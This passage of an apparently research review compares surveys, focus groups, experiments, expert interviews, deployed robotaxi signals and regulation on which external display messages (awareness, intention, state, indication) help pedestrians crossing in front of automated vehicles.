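Interviews and focus groups let people bring up messages that a questionnaire leaves out, though they don't produce exact rankings. Schwartz and Gronier held discussions with 14 people in Luxembourg in April 2021 and published them in December 2025. Before seeing any designs, participants suggested sounds, a smile made of lights, and lights that would change colour when the car detected someone nearby. One wanted a sound to assure people that the car "has seen us and will stop", which combines awareness and intention. A ranking would have forced this person to separate the two.

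The group later voted on which of 20 designs were the safest and which were the easiest to understand. People could vote for more than one design. All 14 chose a green pedestrian crossing projected on the road in both votes, while the most popular design with lights received 10 votes in each. A green crossing invites people to walk, so the winning design gave advice, although people had asked mainly for confirmation that the car had detected them. The votes also don't separate a design's message from its form. A bright crossing on the road is easier to imagine using than an unfamiliar pattern of lights, whatever either one means.

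Participants also thought an automated car should always let pedestrians cross, and should slow down gradually to show that it had detected them. It would then need to communicate only in extreme cases, when it could not stop. Participants wanted cars to keep familiar signals, such as turn signals and white reversing lamps, and not to repeat the same information in another way.

In earlier interviews, Schieben and colleagues showed 26 people in Leeds and Braunschweig pictures of several traffic situations and found that the information they wanted depended on the situation. At a crossing with traffic lights, all 26 expected the vehicle to stop, and they saw no need for messages beyond those of ordinary cars. At a zebra crossing, most wanted more information about what the vehicle would do. In several situations, people wanted confirmation that the vehicle had detected them, whether or not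 they had the right of way. Some also wanted to recognise an automated vehicle at first glance and to know its maximum speed.

The same team held two focus groups with 20 La Rochelle residents about a month after the shuttles left. The residents expected the shuttle to have at least the signals of an ordinary car, which supports the idea that people rank indication low because they take it for granted. They also complained that the shuttle looked the same at both ends, so nobody could tell which way it would set off. This may be why turning scored so highly in La Rochelle.

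### Where the orders agree and differ

The table includes two smaller comparisons from earlier sections. A dash means that there is no comparable result.

| Study | Participants and task | Awareness or intention first? | Turning | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbal and colleagues | 76 people in Europe ranked four types | Tied | Third, as "indications" | Last |
| Merat and colleagues | 664 shuttle users rated five messages | Nearly level, with stopping just ahead of detection | Among the top three | Speed last |
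| Wesseling | 710 people in three countries rated 12 messages | Tied | Just behind the top two | Speed last, automated mode in the middle |
| *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* | 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and specialists ranked six designs | Intention, by a wide margin | – | Mixed with intention |
| Schwartz and Gronier | 14 people in Luxembourg voted on 20 designs | Neither, because advice won | – | – |
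| Kim and Park | 900 South Korean drivers chose messages as if they were pedestrians | Awareness with one choice, nearly level with three | – | – |
| Mahadevan and colleagues | 20 people tried prototypes | Intention, for 13 of 20 | – | – |

The results for turning probably differ because the surveys used different wording. The Uppsala participants ranked "indications", while participants in the other two large surveys were asked about the fact that the car is turning, which scored close to the top. People can want to know that a car is turning without wanting a new way to find out.

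The ranking of state also depends on how surveys word it. Speed came last in both surveys that included it, but automated mode ranked in the middle in the one survey that asked about it.

Awareness and intention may rank so close together because people don't fully separate them. A person who assumes that a car will stop once it has detected her learns both facts from either message, so she has little reason to prefer one. None of the three large surveys tested for this assumption, for example by asking people how useful it would be to know that a car had detected them but was not going to stop.

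Distrust of the technology could also raise the score for awareness. Schieben and colleagues mention a study in which 29 cyclists expected human drivers to notice them more often than automated vehicles would. People who doubt the sensors will want proof that the vehicle has detected them, but they may want it less after a few hundred uneventful crossings. No survey here can test this, because even among the CityMobil2 participants, 82% had interacted with a shuttle only one to five times. One of the people in Luxembourg expected that after five or six years, pedestrians would trust automated cars enough to no longer need visual feedback.

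## What pedestrians do when the messages are shown

Surveys measure what pedestrians would like a car to show them, which may not be what helps them cross. To find out what helps, researchers show people the same approaching car with different messages and record when they feel safe, when they set off and how long they take. The comparison is fair only if nothing but the message changes, but the display's colour, form or amount of information usually changes too.

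### Adding awareness or intention to a self-driving lamp

Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*, made one of the fairest comparisons. Fifty-nine people encountered a seemingly driverless car, either at an intersection without traffic lights or in a parking lot. Each person encountered the car without a display and with four displays: automated status alone, status with awareness, status with intention, and all three. The team could therefore check what an awareness message adds both with and without an intention message.

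People felt safer and trusted the car more with any of the four displays than with none. Most of this benefit came from the status message, which participants said explained why nobody was driving. When the display also showed intention, people found the car more intelligent and easier to understand, and said they felt even safer. Adding awareness to status didn't help further, and participants considered it an obvious gimmick.

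The finding about status is less certain than it looks, because all four displays included it. No one saw a message about awareness or intention without status, or a light with no meaning, so part of the benefit may have come from having any display at all.

The messages had little effect on when people crossed. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of the intersection test, the car approached at 30 km/h, began to brake 25 m away and stopped 7 m short of the pedestrian. People started crossing earliest when the display showed status and intention, and latest when there was no display, but the differences were not statistically significant.

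Many pedestrians may have been able to tell from the car's motion that they could cross, without needing a display. If the car braked steadily, its time to arrival started at 3 seconds, never fell below 2.7 seconds and began to rise after about 1.6 seconds. Pedestrians seem to take such a rise as a sign that they can cross.

Participants in two other road tests, *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022) and Lau's test with a van, set off significantly earlier when a light band signalled that the vehicle would yield. Some of the difference may be because Lau's participants already knew what the light meant. In a simulator study described by Lau and colleagues, people set off earlier when the researchers had explained the displays.

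The awareness message may have slowed people down. According to Lau and colleagues, people took longer to cross when the display showed all three messages than when it showed only status. In their abstract, Faas and colleagues instead report that the display with status and awareness harmed traffic flow. In either case, the awareness display was probably the cause. It imitated eye contact and followed people as they crossed, and interviews suggested that it drew too much of their attention.

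### Why awareness did worse than in surveys

Survey respondents ranked the awareness message at or near the top, but people who saw it displayed thought it a gimmick. This may be partly because people can want a message without acting on it. A pedestrian may like to know that a car has detected her and still wait until it has almost stopped. But the message didn't make people feel any safer either, so they also seem to have valued it less than survey respondents expected to.

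A second explanation is that pedestrians can tell a car has detected them when it yields. If a car brakes for a lone pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, a light confirming detection is redundant. Survey respondents may have been imagining a car that had not yet begun to brake, or one that never did.

An awareness message would be most useful when it is unclear whom the car is braking for, as in the earlier example of the man and woman waiting together. Experiments rarely include such situations. Colley and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested only one automated vehicle with one pedestrian, who had nothing else to do. Faas and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a lone pedestrian gains little from an awareness message, but they don't show that people in a crowd would gain as little.

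Another possible explanation is that people disliked the form of the display, a light that followed them across the road, and not the information it conveyed. If so, awareness messages should do better in another form or at another time, and they did in the next experiment.

### Awareness as a second message

*Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (Dey, Holländer and colleagues, 2020) starts from the finding that pedestrians look at a car's bumper when it is far away and shift their gaze to the windscreen as it gets closer. The team therefore showed a general message on the bumper and, later, a more specific one on the windscreen.

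Participants stood beside a large screen and watched videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h. They moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how willing they were to cross. In the yielding videos, the car began to brake 45 m away and stopped 5 m short. There were four versions:

- The car had no display.
- A turquoise light bar on the bumper began to pulse at 60 m, which meant that the car was yielding.
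- The bar pulsed in the same way, and from 25 m a patch of light on the windscreen pointed to the pedestrian and followed her position.
- The bar pulsed in the same way, and from 25 m a band of light spread across the windscreen, filling it when the car stopped.

The last version is a useful control because it adds light in the same place and at the same distance as the awareness message, but with different information. If people had responded only to the extra light on the windscreen, the two versions should have done equally well.

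The table shows when the slider positions of the 24 people analysed differed significantly, in half-second steps before the car stopped.

| More willing to cross with | Than with | Seconds before the car stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding light | No display | 5.0, and from 4.0 to 1.5 |
| Yielding light and awareness | Yielding light alone | 5.5 to 1.5 |
| Yielding light and stopping progress | Yielding light alone | 1.0 only |
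| Yielding light and awareness | Yielding light and stopping progress | 4.0 to 2.0 |

Awareness thus helped even though people already knew the car was yielding. One participant explained that a car can slow down for many reasons, and that the light felt like a personal acknowledgement. Participants struggled to tell from the progress bar where the car would stop, so the bar may have done poorly more because of how it was drawn than because of the information it gave. A line projected on the road might have done better.

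However, people were already more willing to cross 5.5 seconds before the car stopped, when the two versions should have looked identical. If the car braked steadily, the windscreen light came on only about 4.1 seconds before the stop. People may have been more confident because they knew that a second signal was coming. The car may also have braked less evenly than the paper describes. In the paper, the pulsing starts about 9 seconds before the stop, but with steady braking it would start at 6.8 seconds.

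The patch of light conveyed both awareness and intention. The researchers meant it to tell the pedestrian that the car had recognised her and was going to yield to her, and the light never appeared on a car that drove on. The experiment therefore shows the value of making an intention message specific ("yielding to you"), but not what people would do if they learned only that the car had detected them.

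People's preferences did not match the slider results. Of the 25 people who ranked the four versions, 13 preferred the progress bar to the awareness light and 12 preferred the light. Some who chose the bar doubted that the light was tracking them and expected it to be harder to interpret on a busy street. Almost everyone ranked both windscreen versions above the bumper light and put the version without a display last. Participants always tried the version without a display first, so their lack of practice may explain some of its poor results. The researchers shuffled the order of the other three.

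In some videos, the car slowed to 20 km/h and then kept going. Without a display, people became more willing to cross as it slowed, then realised their mistake. They did not make this mistake when the bumper light stayed steady instead of pulsing. They had learned that the light pulses when the car is yielding, so they could infer that the car would not stop.

### One message or two, on a car and a bus

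That inference may also explain an odd result from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In *One Solution Fits all?*, Lau, Jipp and Oehl tested how much information a light band should convey and whether a bus needs to convey more than a car. In their online experiment, 155 people watched videos of an automated car and an automated bus approaching at 20 km/h in a space shared by vehicles and pedestrians. Both vehicles always stopped for pedestrians.

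Everyone saw both vehicles without a display, with a steady cyan band that showed automated status, and with a band that also gave information that differed between three groups. For 52 people, the band pulsed slowly to show that the vehicle was braking. For 50, a segment of the band lit up when the vehicle detected them, and the segment then followed them as they crossed. For the other 53, the band pulsed until the vehicle stopped, and then the segment lit up.

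| Average rating | No display | Status alone | Status and a further message |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the vehicle's behaviour improved safety (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 3.68 | 5.52 |
| How well the vehicle informed them (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 3.49 | 5.63 |
| How pleasant the encounter was (1 to 9) | 5.67 | 5.42 | 6.77 |

Showing only the automation status did worse than no display for both safety and information, the opposite of what Faas and colleagues found. Lau, Jipp and Oehl suggest that participants had expected more than the status because the instructions had also explained the other signals. The steady light may also have worried them. If a band normally pulses when a vehicle brakes, or lights a segment when it detects someone, people can reasonably take a steady band to mean that the vehicle is not going to stop or has not detected anyone. The effect of a status lamp could therefore depend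 on what else people think it can show.

The three further messages barely differed from one another. On a scale from 1 (confusing) to 5 (clear), awareness averaged 3.78, intention 3.51 and the two together 3.74, but these differences were not significant. The only significant difference was that people who saw the awareness message felt more in control than those who saw the intention message. An earlier study with the same light band at a street crossing also found no differences between the three.

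This doesn't prove that the messages are equally good. Each person saw only one of the three, and safety ratings varied widely, so the study would probably have missed a real difference of half a point between two groups. The vehicles also stopped in every video, which made awareness and intention interchangeable. Someone who saw a light respond to her and then saw the vehicle stop could treat the light as a yielding signal, even if it was meant to show awareness.

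People felt slightly less safe with the bus than with the car (4.48 compared with 4.71), but the displays had much the same effect for both vehicles. People always saw the car first, so the small difference could be partly due to the order.

### The Uppsala designs

In a 2026 experiment, Cumbal and colleagues in the Uppsala group wanted to find the best way to convey awareness. They first had 67 people sketch displays over four rounds. Participants could build on earlier sketches and read an expert's comments on them. Most of the sketches used lights. Bolder ideas included a robot bus driver that gets out to reassure pedestrians, barriers that stop people from crossing, and a "wall of light" that shows the silhouettes of the people the bus has detected.

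The researchers built one design from the most frequent ideas (the popular design) and another from new ideas that the expert rated highly (the innovative design). For comparison, they combined two displays from earlier research. The innovative design depended heavily on the judgement of the expert, a member of the team whose ratings correlated only weakly with those of two further experts (0.11 and 0.23).

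| | Popular design | Innovative design | Comparison design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, at 16 m | Pedestrian icon | Green zone on the road that turns towards the pedestrian | Eye-like circles that turn towards the pedestrian |
| Intention, at 5 m | Light band turns green | Light band turns green | Cyan band begins to pulse |
| Help with crossing, later | Projected zebra crossing | Projected arrow | Nothing new |

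All three designs showed awareness and then intention, so the experiment could compare designs but not types of message. The designs also differed in colour, form and amount of information. The popular and innovative designs used green and projected something close to advice, but the comparison design did neither. One participant said its blue lights "did not give me the feeling that it was safe".

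A new group watched videos of a bus with each design and pressed a key when they felt safe to cross. The researchers analysed data from 118 people, although, judging by the printed statistics, the test of response times included only 109. Response times differed significantly between designs (F(2, 216) = 3.80, p = .024), but design accounted for only about 1% of the variation (η² = .009). People pressed the key sooner with the popular design than with the comparison design, and no other difference was significant.

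The popular and comparison designs differed by 1.23 standard deviations in how people rated the experience, but by only 0.23 in response times. A designer who looked only at the ratings would think the popular design was far better, even though it hardly changed how soon people felt safe.

The timing of the messages may explain part of this. The bus travelled at 36 km/h and began to slow at 20 m, like the car in the running example. If it braked steadily, the awareness message appeared 0.4 seconds after braking began and the intention message 1.6 seconds later, when the bus had lost half its speed. People who were good at judging braking would hardly have needed the second message.

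The green light may have contributed more to the popular design's faster responses than the pedestrian icon, which Cumbal and colleagues mainly credit. Their graph shows a clear upturn in key presses at 5 m, when the band turned green, but the icon had been visible since 16 m. The team could have tested this by showing each without the other.

Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *How Should External Human-Machine Interfaces Behave?* Their online experiment with 1,434 people tested the effects of a display's colour, position, message and activation distance. The messages were "Walk", "Don't walk", "Will stop", "Won't stop" and a light bar, so the experiment could separate advice from intention, but it did not test awareness.

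### Do more messages mean more work?

More information doesn't always make a decision harder, even though every additional message takes some attention. *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025) tested this with lights that showed how soon a car would arrive, with green for at least 5.1 seconds, yellow for 3.7 to 5.1 seconds and red for less. Twenty-four people watched videos of cars passing one after another without slowing, and pressed a key when they would have crossed. In the full version, each car used all three colours. In five simpler versions, the lights used only one or two colours and were otherwise off.

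To measure mental workload, the researchers played a stream of low tones while people watched the traffic, and asked them to count the occasional high ones. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response to each high tone, which comes about a third of a second later and is weaker when another task takes up attention.

People made safer choices with the three-colour display than with four of the five simpler versions, rejecting more short gaps and accepting more long ones. When half the cars had no display, the three-colour version also caused less workload than yellow and red alone. In that traffic, a car showing no light could have been either far away or without a display. The green-only version did about as well as the three-colour one, so a designer could use it instead and show much less.

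The experiment varied the amount of information but not its type, and people already knew the three colours from traffic lights. A car that shows both awareness and intention gives two types of information, often through unfamiliar signals. The evidence on such combinations is mixed. People who saw all three messages from Faas and colleagues took longer to cross, and some Uppsala participants found the many signals in the popular design slightly overwhelming, but the DLR participants found two messages as clear as one.

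Timing could explain why some combinations work better than others. In the DLR videos, the awareness segment came on only after the vehicle had stopped pulsing, and in the experiment by Dey, Holländer and colleagues, the windscreen light came on well after the bumper light, so people could deal with one message before the next appeared. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments compared showing the same two messages together with showing them in sequence.

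### After several encounters

Most participants in these experiments were seeing a display for the first time or had just had it explained. *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles* (Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, 2022) tested the same people in three sessions within five days. A car with a hidden driver approached at 20 km/h and either yielded or drove past. Participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross.

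One group of 7 people saw a light indicating that the car was automated. For another group of 10, the part of the roof light nearest the pedestrian also lit up when the car was 22 m away, pulsing if the car was yielding and staying steady if it was not. Each person encountered the automated car 20 times per session, after four encounters with an ordinary car whose driver was visible.

The table shows the average share of the car's approach, from 40 m to 2 m, during which people felt safe to cross.

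| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding, status alone | 79% | 84% | 87% |
| Yielding, status with awareness and intention | 81% | 83% | 84% |
| Yielding, ordinary car (both groups) | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Not yielding, status alone | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| Not yielding, status with awareness | 49% | 45% | 48% |

The two displays did not differ significantly overall. Over the three sessions, results improved most for the ordinary car, which had no display, so people were probably getting used to the task and the car's braking as well as learning what the lights meant. The additional messages may have helped at close range. By the third session, people who saw them felt safe in every trial once the yielding car was within 10 m, while the status group still became less confident at about 5 m. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

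The last row matters because people might take "I see you" to mean "I will stop". In this case, which most experiments leave out, the car showed that it had detected the pedestrian but drove on anyway. People felt no safer in front of it than in front of a car that showed only its status, and nobody felt safe once it was within 10 m. This is reassuring, but the participants had learned that a yielding car would pulse, so a steady segment came close to signalling that the car would not yield. A display that could show only awareness might still mislead people.

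The first study of this kind was *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent* (Faas, Kao and Baumann, 2020). According to Joisten and colleagues, people in that study also attended three sessions, and as they gained experience they made decisions faster and felt safer and more confident about crossing. Three sessions can show how quickly people learn a signal, but they are too few to show whether people stop checking that the car is slowing down after years of daily crossings.

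### What each kind of test can establish

Videos are best for finding out whether people understand a message. Every participant sees the car approach in the same way, and an online study can include hundreds of people. Dey, Holländer and colleagues cite evidence that people judge a car's arrival time similarly on video and in real life. But people watching a video face no danger and may take more risks. They also don't walk, so a video study could not have shown that a tracking light slows people down while they cross.

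Virtual reality is the best setting for studying over-reliance because people can walk across the road and researchers can safely stage failures, such as a car that shows a yielding signal but keeps its speed. It is less suitable for testing how far away people can see a display because, as Lau and colleagues point out, a light may look different in a headset than on a real street.

Road tests have real light and real braking, and people respond to a vehicle that could hurt them. Because of that risk, the vehicles are usually slow and researchers can't show dangerous messages. A hidden driver also can't brake exactly the same way every time, and participants sometimes realize that someone is driving. Joisten and colleagues had to exclude three of their 21 participants for this reason.

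Barendse (2019), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the same 28 people on a public road, in virtual reality and with 360-degree video. The car's display was blank, gave advice ("Wait" or "Walk") or described the car ("Drive" or "Brake"). Both kinds of text made people feel safe for longer when the car stopped and for less time when it did not. Advice had the larger effect on this measure, but otherwise the type of information made little difference. Because both were short texts on the same display, the experiment separates the effect of content from that of form better than most of the others do. It is less useful for comparing the settings, because everyone did the crossing task on the road first and in the other two settings later.

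No experiment of this size can show whether a message prevents accidents. Suppose pedestrians step out dangerously in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and a message halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need to observe about 47,000 encounters with the message and 47,000 without it. Joisten's 17 participants had about 1,200 encounters in total. To collect enough encounters, researchers would have to observe fleets of automated cars on public roads, with the message switched on in some cars and off in others.

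## How designers, companies and regulators order the messages

Experiments have not shown which messages prevent accidents, but carmakers still have to decide what to put on their vehicles, and regulators have to decide what to allow. They have rarely ranked the four types of message as the Uppsala participants did, so their order has to be inferred from what they recommend, build and permit.

### What researchers would put on a car

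For *Vulnerable road users and the coming wave of automated vehicles*, Tabone, de Winter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines. The video interviews took place in May and June 2020 and lasted 45 minutes to two hours. Tabone condensed each one into about 700 words, which the interviewee then corrected. Two of the interviews were with pairs of colleagues, so there are 14 summaries.

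Nobody had to rank message types, but intention has the most support in the summaries. At least nine of the 14 support telling people what the vehicle is going to do. Four treat its status or driving mode as worth showing, usually alongside intention. The summaries rarely mention turn signals and stop lamps, although Marieke Martens of Eindhoven University of Technology expects automated cars to keep them.

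The overview of the interviews recommends that vehicles convey "their state" and not instruct pedestrians. "State" here means anything about the vehicle, including its intentions, and not just its driving mode. The recommendation therefore doesn't mean that these researchers rank driving mode first.

They disagree most about awareness. Martens accepts that people often say they want to know whether a car has detected them, but thinks cars should not show it, because people could misunderstand the message and end up in unsafe situations. With several people nearby, it would also be hard to show whom the message was for. She would rather the car showed that it plans to stop and, ideally, where. Natasha Merat, who led the CityMobil2 survey, stresses that pedestrians consider it important to know they have been detected, though she sees the same difficulty with groups. Riender Happee of Delft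 University of Technology suggests augmented-reality glasses, which could tell one person that a car had detected her without misleading anyone else.

Josef Krems and Claudia Ackermann of Chemnitz University of Technology would avoid external displays unless the benefits were large, because braking already shows a pedestrian that the car has detected her and intends to stop. In their view, a display would be useful only when she was still unsure of that, and most encounters don't need one to convey awareness.

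Most of the group oppose having the car advise pedestrians what to do. Azra Habibovic, whose team developed the AVIP light strip, warns that an instruction could lead to legal disputes, because a car can't be sure that neighbouring vehicles will stop too. But Krems and Ackermann report that participants in their research wanted instructions and found information about the vehicle's status ambiguous and less trustworthy. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also sees value in telling pedestrians what the car expects of them, though he said he was retired and new to the subject.

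Most of the experts also oppose text, which needs translating, takes time to read and may be illegible from a distance. Tabone and colleagues call this a dilemma, since several experiments have found text effective or popular. Those results may be compatible with the experts' objections, because participants judge one display, in a language they read, on one car that is stopping for them, while a designer has to consider everyone else on the street.

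These interviews are good evidence of what leading academics thought in 2020, but they don't represent the whole profession. Tabone's team chose people partly for their citation counts and gave preference to senior members of one European research project. None of the interviewees represented a carmaker or a regulator. Several had run the studies that the others relied on, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Tran and colleagues propose a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions in several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. That would be a good opportunity to have professionals rank the same list as the public.

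### How carmakers' researchers sort the same requests

In *eHMI Design*, General Motors researchers Shmueli and Degani (2023) set out a design process that begins with pedestrians' needs. They describe a study on the company's campus in which 36 employees met a car that seemed to be driving itself. The driver wore a helmet, kept his hands low on the wheel and avoided any movement that might suggest he had noticed them. The researchers then stopped people to interview them and sorted their comments.

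| What the comment asked for | Comments |
|---|---|
| A general notice that the car intends to stop | 10 |
| Personal acknowledgement that it is stopping for them | 14 |
| Guidance or warnings | 6 |
| A more elaborate dialogue | 2 |
| A continuous signal while the car waits | 6 |
| A signal that it is about to drive off | 10 |

Shmueli and Degani count the first four rows as "intent to stop & yield" and conclude that this was the main need, with 32 comments. But the largest single group wanted to know "that the vehicle is planning to stop for ME", which combines intention with awareness. The researchers sorted the comments by stages of the encounter (stopping, waiting and driving off), so awareness had no category of its own. The totals therefore suggest a clear preference for intention, although the comments themselves show the same near tie between intention and awareness as the surveys.

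Shmueli and Degani's proposed design includes awareness. They list seven kinds of information from an ISO technical report: mode, state, perception, recognition and acknowledgement, belief state, intent, and guidance. Carmakers may choose among these, and Shmueli and Degani order the messages by when a pedestrian needs them instead of by importance. A small cyan lamp could show the driving mode from far away. Next would come a mild "I see you" cue that reflects where the pedestrian is. A more noticeable signal would then show people 40 to 60 m away that the car intends to stop. They advise against telling anyone it is safe to cross unless the car can guarantee it for the whole road.

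The distances are open to question. Martens expects displays to help most at short range, because people further away rely on the vehicle's speed and distance. Happee likewise finds that displays are hard to recognise from far away and most useful at low speeds. An early signal saves pedestrians the most time, provided they can read it.

### A review of 620 publications

Tran and colleagues searched four databases in July 2025 and found 2,400 records, or 1,961 after removing duplicates. They kept 512 publications after screening and added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews, for a total of 620. External displays were a main subject in 563 of these and a minor one in the other 57.

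The first author screened every record twice and coded all the publications by hand. A second author checked a random tenth of the screening decisions, and a document-analysis program flagged possible omissions in the coding. The categories covered the kind of display each study examined, the aspect of the display it focused on, and the setting.

Message content was the most studied aspect of design, covered in 89 of 620 publications, just ahead of vehicle motion with 88. The category also includes tone, politeness and whether a message describes the car or instructs the pedestrian. The published totals do not divide the 89 by message type, so it is unclear whether researchers have studied awareness or intention more. Even a breakdown by type would not measure how useful each message was.

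The team looked for agreement among researchers in the 55 reviews and taxonomies in their collection. They report a consensus that some form of interaction is indispensable and that cars should inform pedestrians, not instruct them. They also report that communication should at least replace eye contact, so that people feel acknowledged. This makes awareness a minimum requirement, which Martens would dispute. The passage on consensus cites only three of the 55 reviews, so "consensus" is a strong word. The team also found that researchers often put intention ahead of detection.

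The review's best-known result is that research papers and concept cars contain a wide variety of displays, working vehicles use fewer, and regulations cover fewer still, mainly lamps and their colours. To survey the industry, the team searched the websites and press coverage of 47 companies and added designs from an earlier collection. They found 29 concepts for passenger cars but only 10 deployments.

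The range of designs clearly narrows at the regulatory stage. The narrowing is less clear among working vehicles, because ten deployments would contain fewer ideas than hundreds of papers even if companies chose designs at random. Those ten still include text, emoji, symbols, coloured lights and specially designed horn sounds. The narrowing also mostly affects the form of the display rather than the message. For example, a company can replace a smiling grille with a light strip and still tell pedestrians that the car will yield.

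Tran and colleagues go beyond their counts and recommend that every automated vehicle have a basic set of simple visual signals that clarify its automation status and intention. Manufacturers could add other messages for particular places or users, such as people with sensory impairments. Standards would set features such as colour, brightness and position without prescribing a single design. The basic set does not include awareness, although the team had reported that acknowledging pedestrians was part of the consensus.

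The proposal is reasonable, but the review doesn't show that status and intention work best. The studies measured outcomes too differently for the team to combine their results statistically. The review also covers only peer-reviewed work in English, and the team warns that it has little information about what Chinese companies do on the road.

### What working vehicles show

In November 2018, Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* reported that Ford's test cars had a screen above the windshield that blinked to signal their movements, and that Drive.ai's robotaxis near Dallas displayed English text on their sides. Waymo had no special signals then, but it has since added several, mostly on the dome that covers its roof sensors.

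Waymo first used the dome to help riders find their car, by displaying their initials. In May 2023 it added icons of a person getting in or out, to warn others that a door might open. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) justifies the icons by citing San Francisco's transport agency, which lists cyclists hitting opened doors as the second most common kind of collision that causes injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two messages about pedestrians that the company added in October 2023. Moving grey and white rectangles show pedestrians that the car is yielding, and a yellow pedestrian symbol shows drivers behind, who may not be able to see why the car has stopped, that someone is crossing.

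The table sorts the signals into the four types. Unless the text cites another source, the descriptions come from Tran and colleagues, whose survey of deployments ends in 2025.

| Vehicle | Signal | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Moving grey and white rectangles | Intention |
| Waymo | Yellow pedestrian symbol | Awareness, but addressed to drivers behind |
| Waymo | Icon of a rider getting in or out | None of the four |
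| Waymo | Rider's initials | None of the four |
| Zoox | Turn signals | Indication |
| Zoox | Coloured lights | Unclear without knowing what each colour means |
| Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai | No documented extra display | Indication only, from ordinary signals |
| WeRide | Ordinary horn, used as local drivers use it | None of the four |
| Navya shuttles | Text, symbols and emoji | Depends on the message |
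| Drive.ai | "Waiting for you to cross" | Mainly intention, but implies awareness |
| Mercedes-Benz | Turquoise marker lamps | State |

None of these vehicles has a documented signal that tells a pedestrian only that it has detected her. Waymo's cars constantly track the people around them, and the company uses that information to explain a stop to other drivers. The car shows the person crossing that it is yielding. Martens recommended this order, though Waymo has not said that it followed her reasoning.

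The dome also displays messages that the list of four types leaves out. Companies that carry passengers have to prevent people from getting into the wrong car or opening a door into a cyclist's path, and Waymo addressed these problems first. The Uppsala participants ranked information for pedestrians, so they had no reason to consider either problem.

The entries for Chinese companies are the least certain, because Tran and colleagues could have missed a display described only in Chinese. They found that Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on the motion of their cars. Many privately owned cars in China, by contrast, carry turquoise lamps.

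In a post about cyclists, Waymo cites a comparison over 56.7 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. The reduction reflects everything about how the cars drive, including early braking and the absence of fatigue, so it doesn't measure how much the roof display contributed. But this safety record may help explain why companies have not treated displays as urgent.

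### Why state comes last for pedestrians and early for regulators

The first new message that regulators have started to specify is state, shown by a lamp for automated mode, although the Uppsala participants ranked state last. None of the national rules that Tran and colleagues found specifies an awareness or intention message.

The two orders differ less than they seem to. Regulators had already put indication first, since cars have long needed turn signals and stop lamps. Pedestrians ranked "state" low partly because a car's speed doesn't interest them; automated mode did better when a survey asked about it separately. A draft rule that permits a lamp may mean only that regulators can describe the lamp precisely and expect it to do little harm, and doesn't imply that they consider it the most useful message. Even so, regulators are working on state rather than on the two messages that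 pedestrians want most. There are several possible reasons, some better supported than others.

Regulators may favor a lamp showing automated mode over a yielding message partly because a car's mode is certain, while its plan to yield can change. This is an inference, since no regulator seems to have given it as the reason. A robotaxi with no human controls is in automated mode all day, so its lamp is wrong only if it breaks. If each of 1,000 robotaxis showed a yielding message 50 times a day, and the plan changed after one message in 10,000, the fleet would still show five false yielding messages every day.

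Certainty alone can't explain regulators' priorities. A car can also reliably detect its speed and whether its brakes are on, but regulators have not made speed displays or front brake lamps a priority. A message that is easy to get right is easier to regulate, but there also has to be some demand for it.

Regulators may also have chosen the mode lamp because its message, that the vehicle is driving itself, is true for everyone who sees it. The lamp therefore avoids the problem of messages reaching the wrong person, which several of Tabone's interviewees raise. This is again an inference, and it explains only why the lamp is safe to show to a crowd, since a message that is true for everyone may still not help anyone decide when to cross.

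Supporters of the lamps have told the UN that police and emergency services need to recognise automated cars, so the demand comes partly from people who are not trying to cross. A pedestrian would have no reason to consider that need in a survey about her own. This reason for the lamps is weaker for robotaxis, which can already be recognised by their appearance. *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles* describes the company's online course, which teaches police and ambulance crews to look for a white Jaguar with Waymo's name on it and a large sensor array on the roof. A lamp would be more useful to them on a private car that looks like any other.

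Liability is the reason professionals mention most openly. Martens says it influences how manufacturers address pedestrians, and both Habibovic and the General Motors researchers give it as a reason to avoid instructions. The same concern may have kept intention messages out of the rules, but that is an inference, since the documented concern is about instructions. A car that shows "yielding" and then drives on would surely invite a lawsuit, but Waymo introduced a yielding message anyway. Liability can also be a reason to use displays. Tabone and colleagues report the view that manufacturers will want their cars to communicate at least something, partly to protect themselves. A record of what a car displayed could also help settle who was at fault.

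The way regulators divide their work may matter as much as any of these. At the UN, one working party deals with lighting and another with automated driving. A mode lamp suits the lighting group, whose experts can specify its colour, brightness and position, then test it in a laboratory. To approve a yielding message, they would also have to judge when the software may show it and how reliably the car must then stop. This explanation is also inferred, but unlike the others it accounts for why regulators have moved fastest on the message that most resembles the lamps they already regulate.
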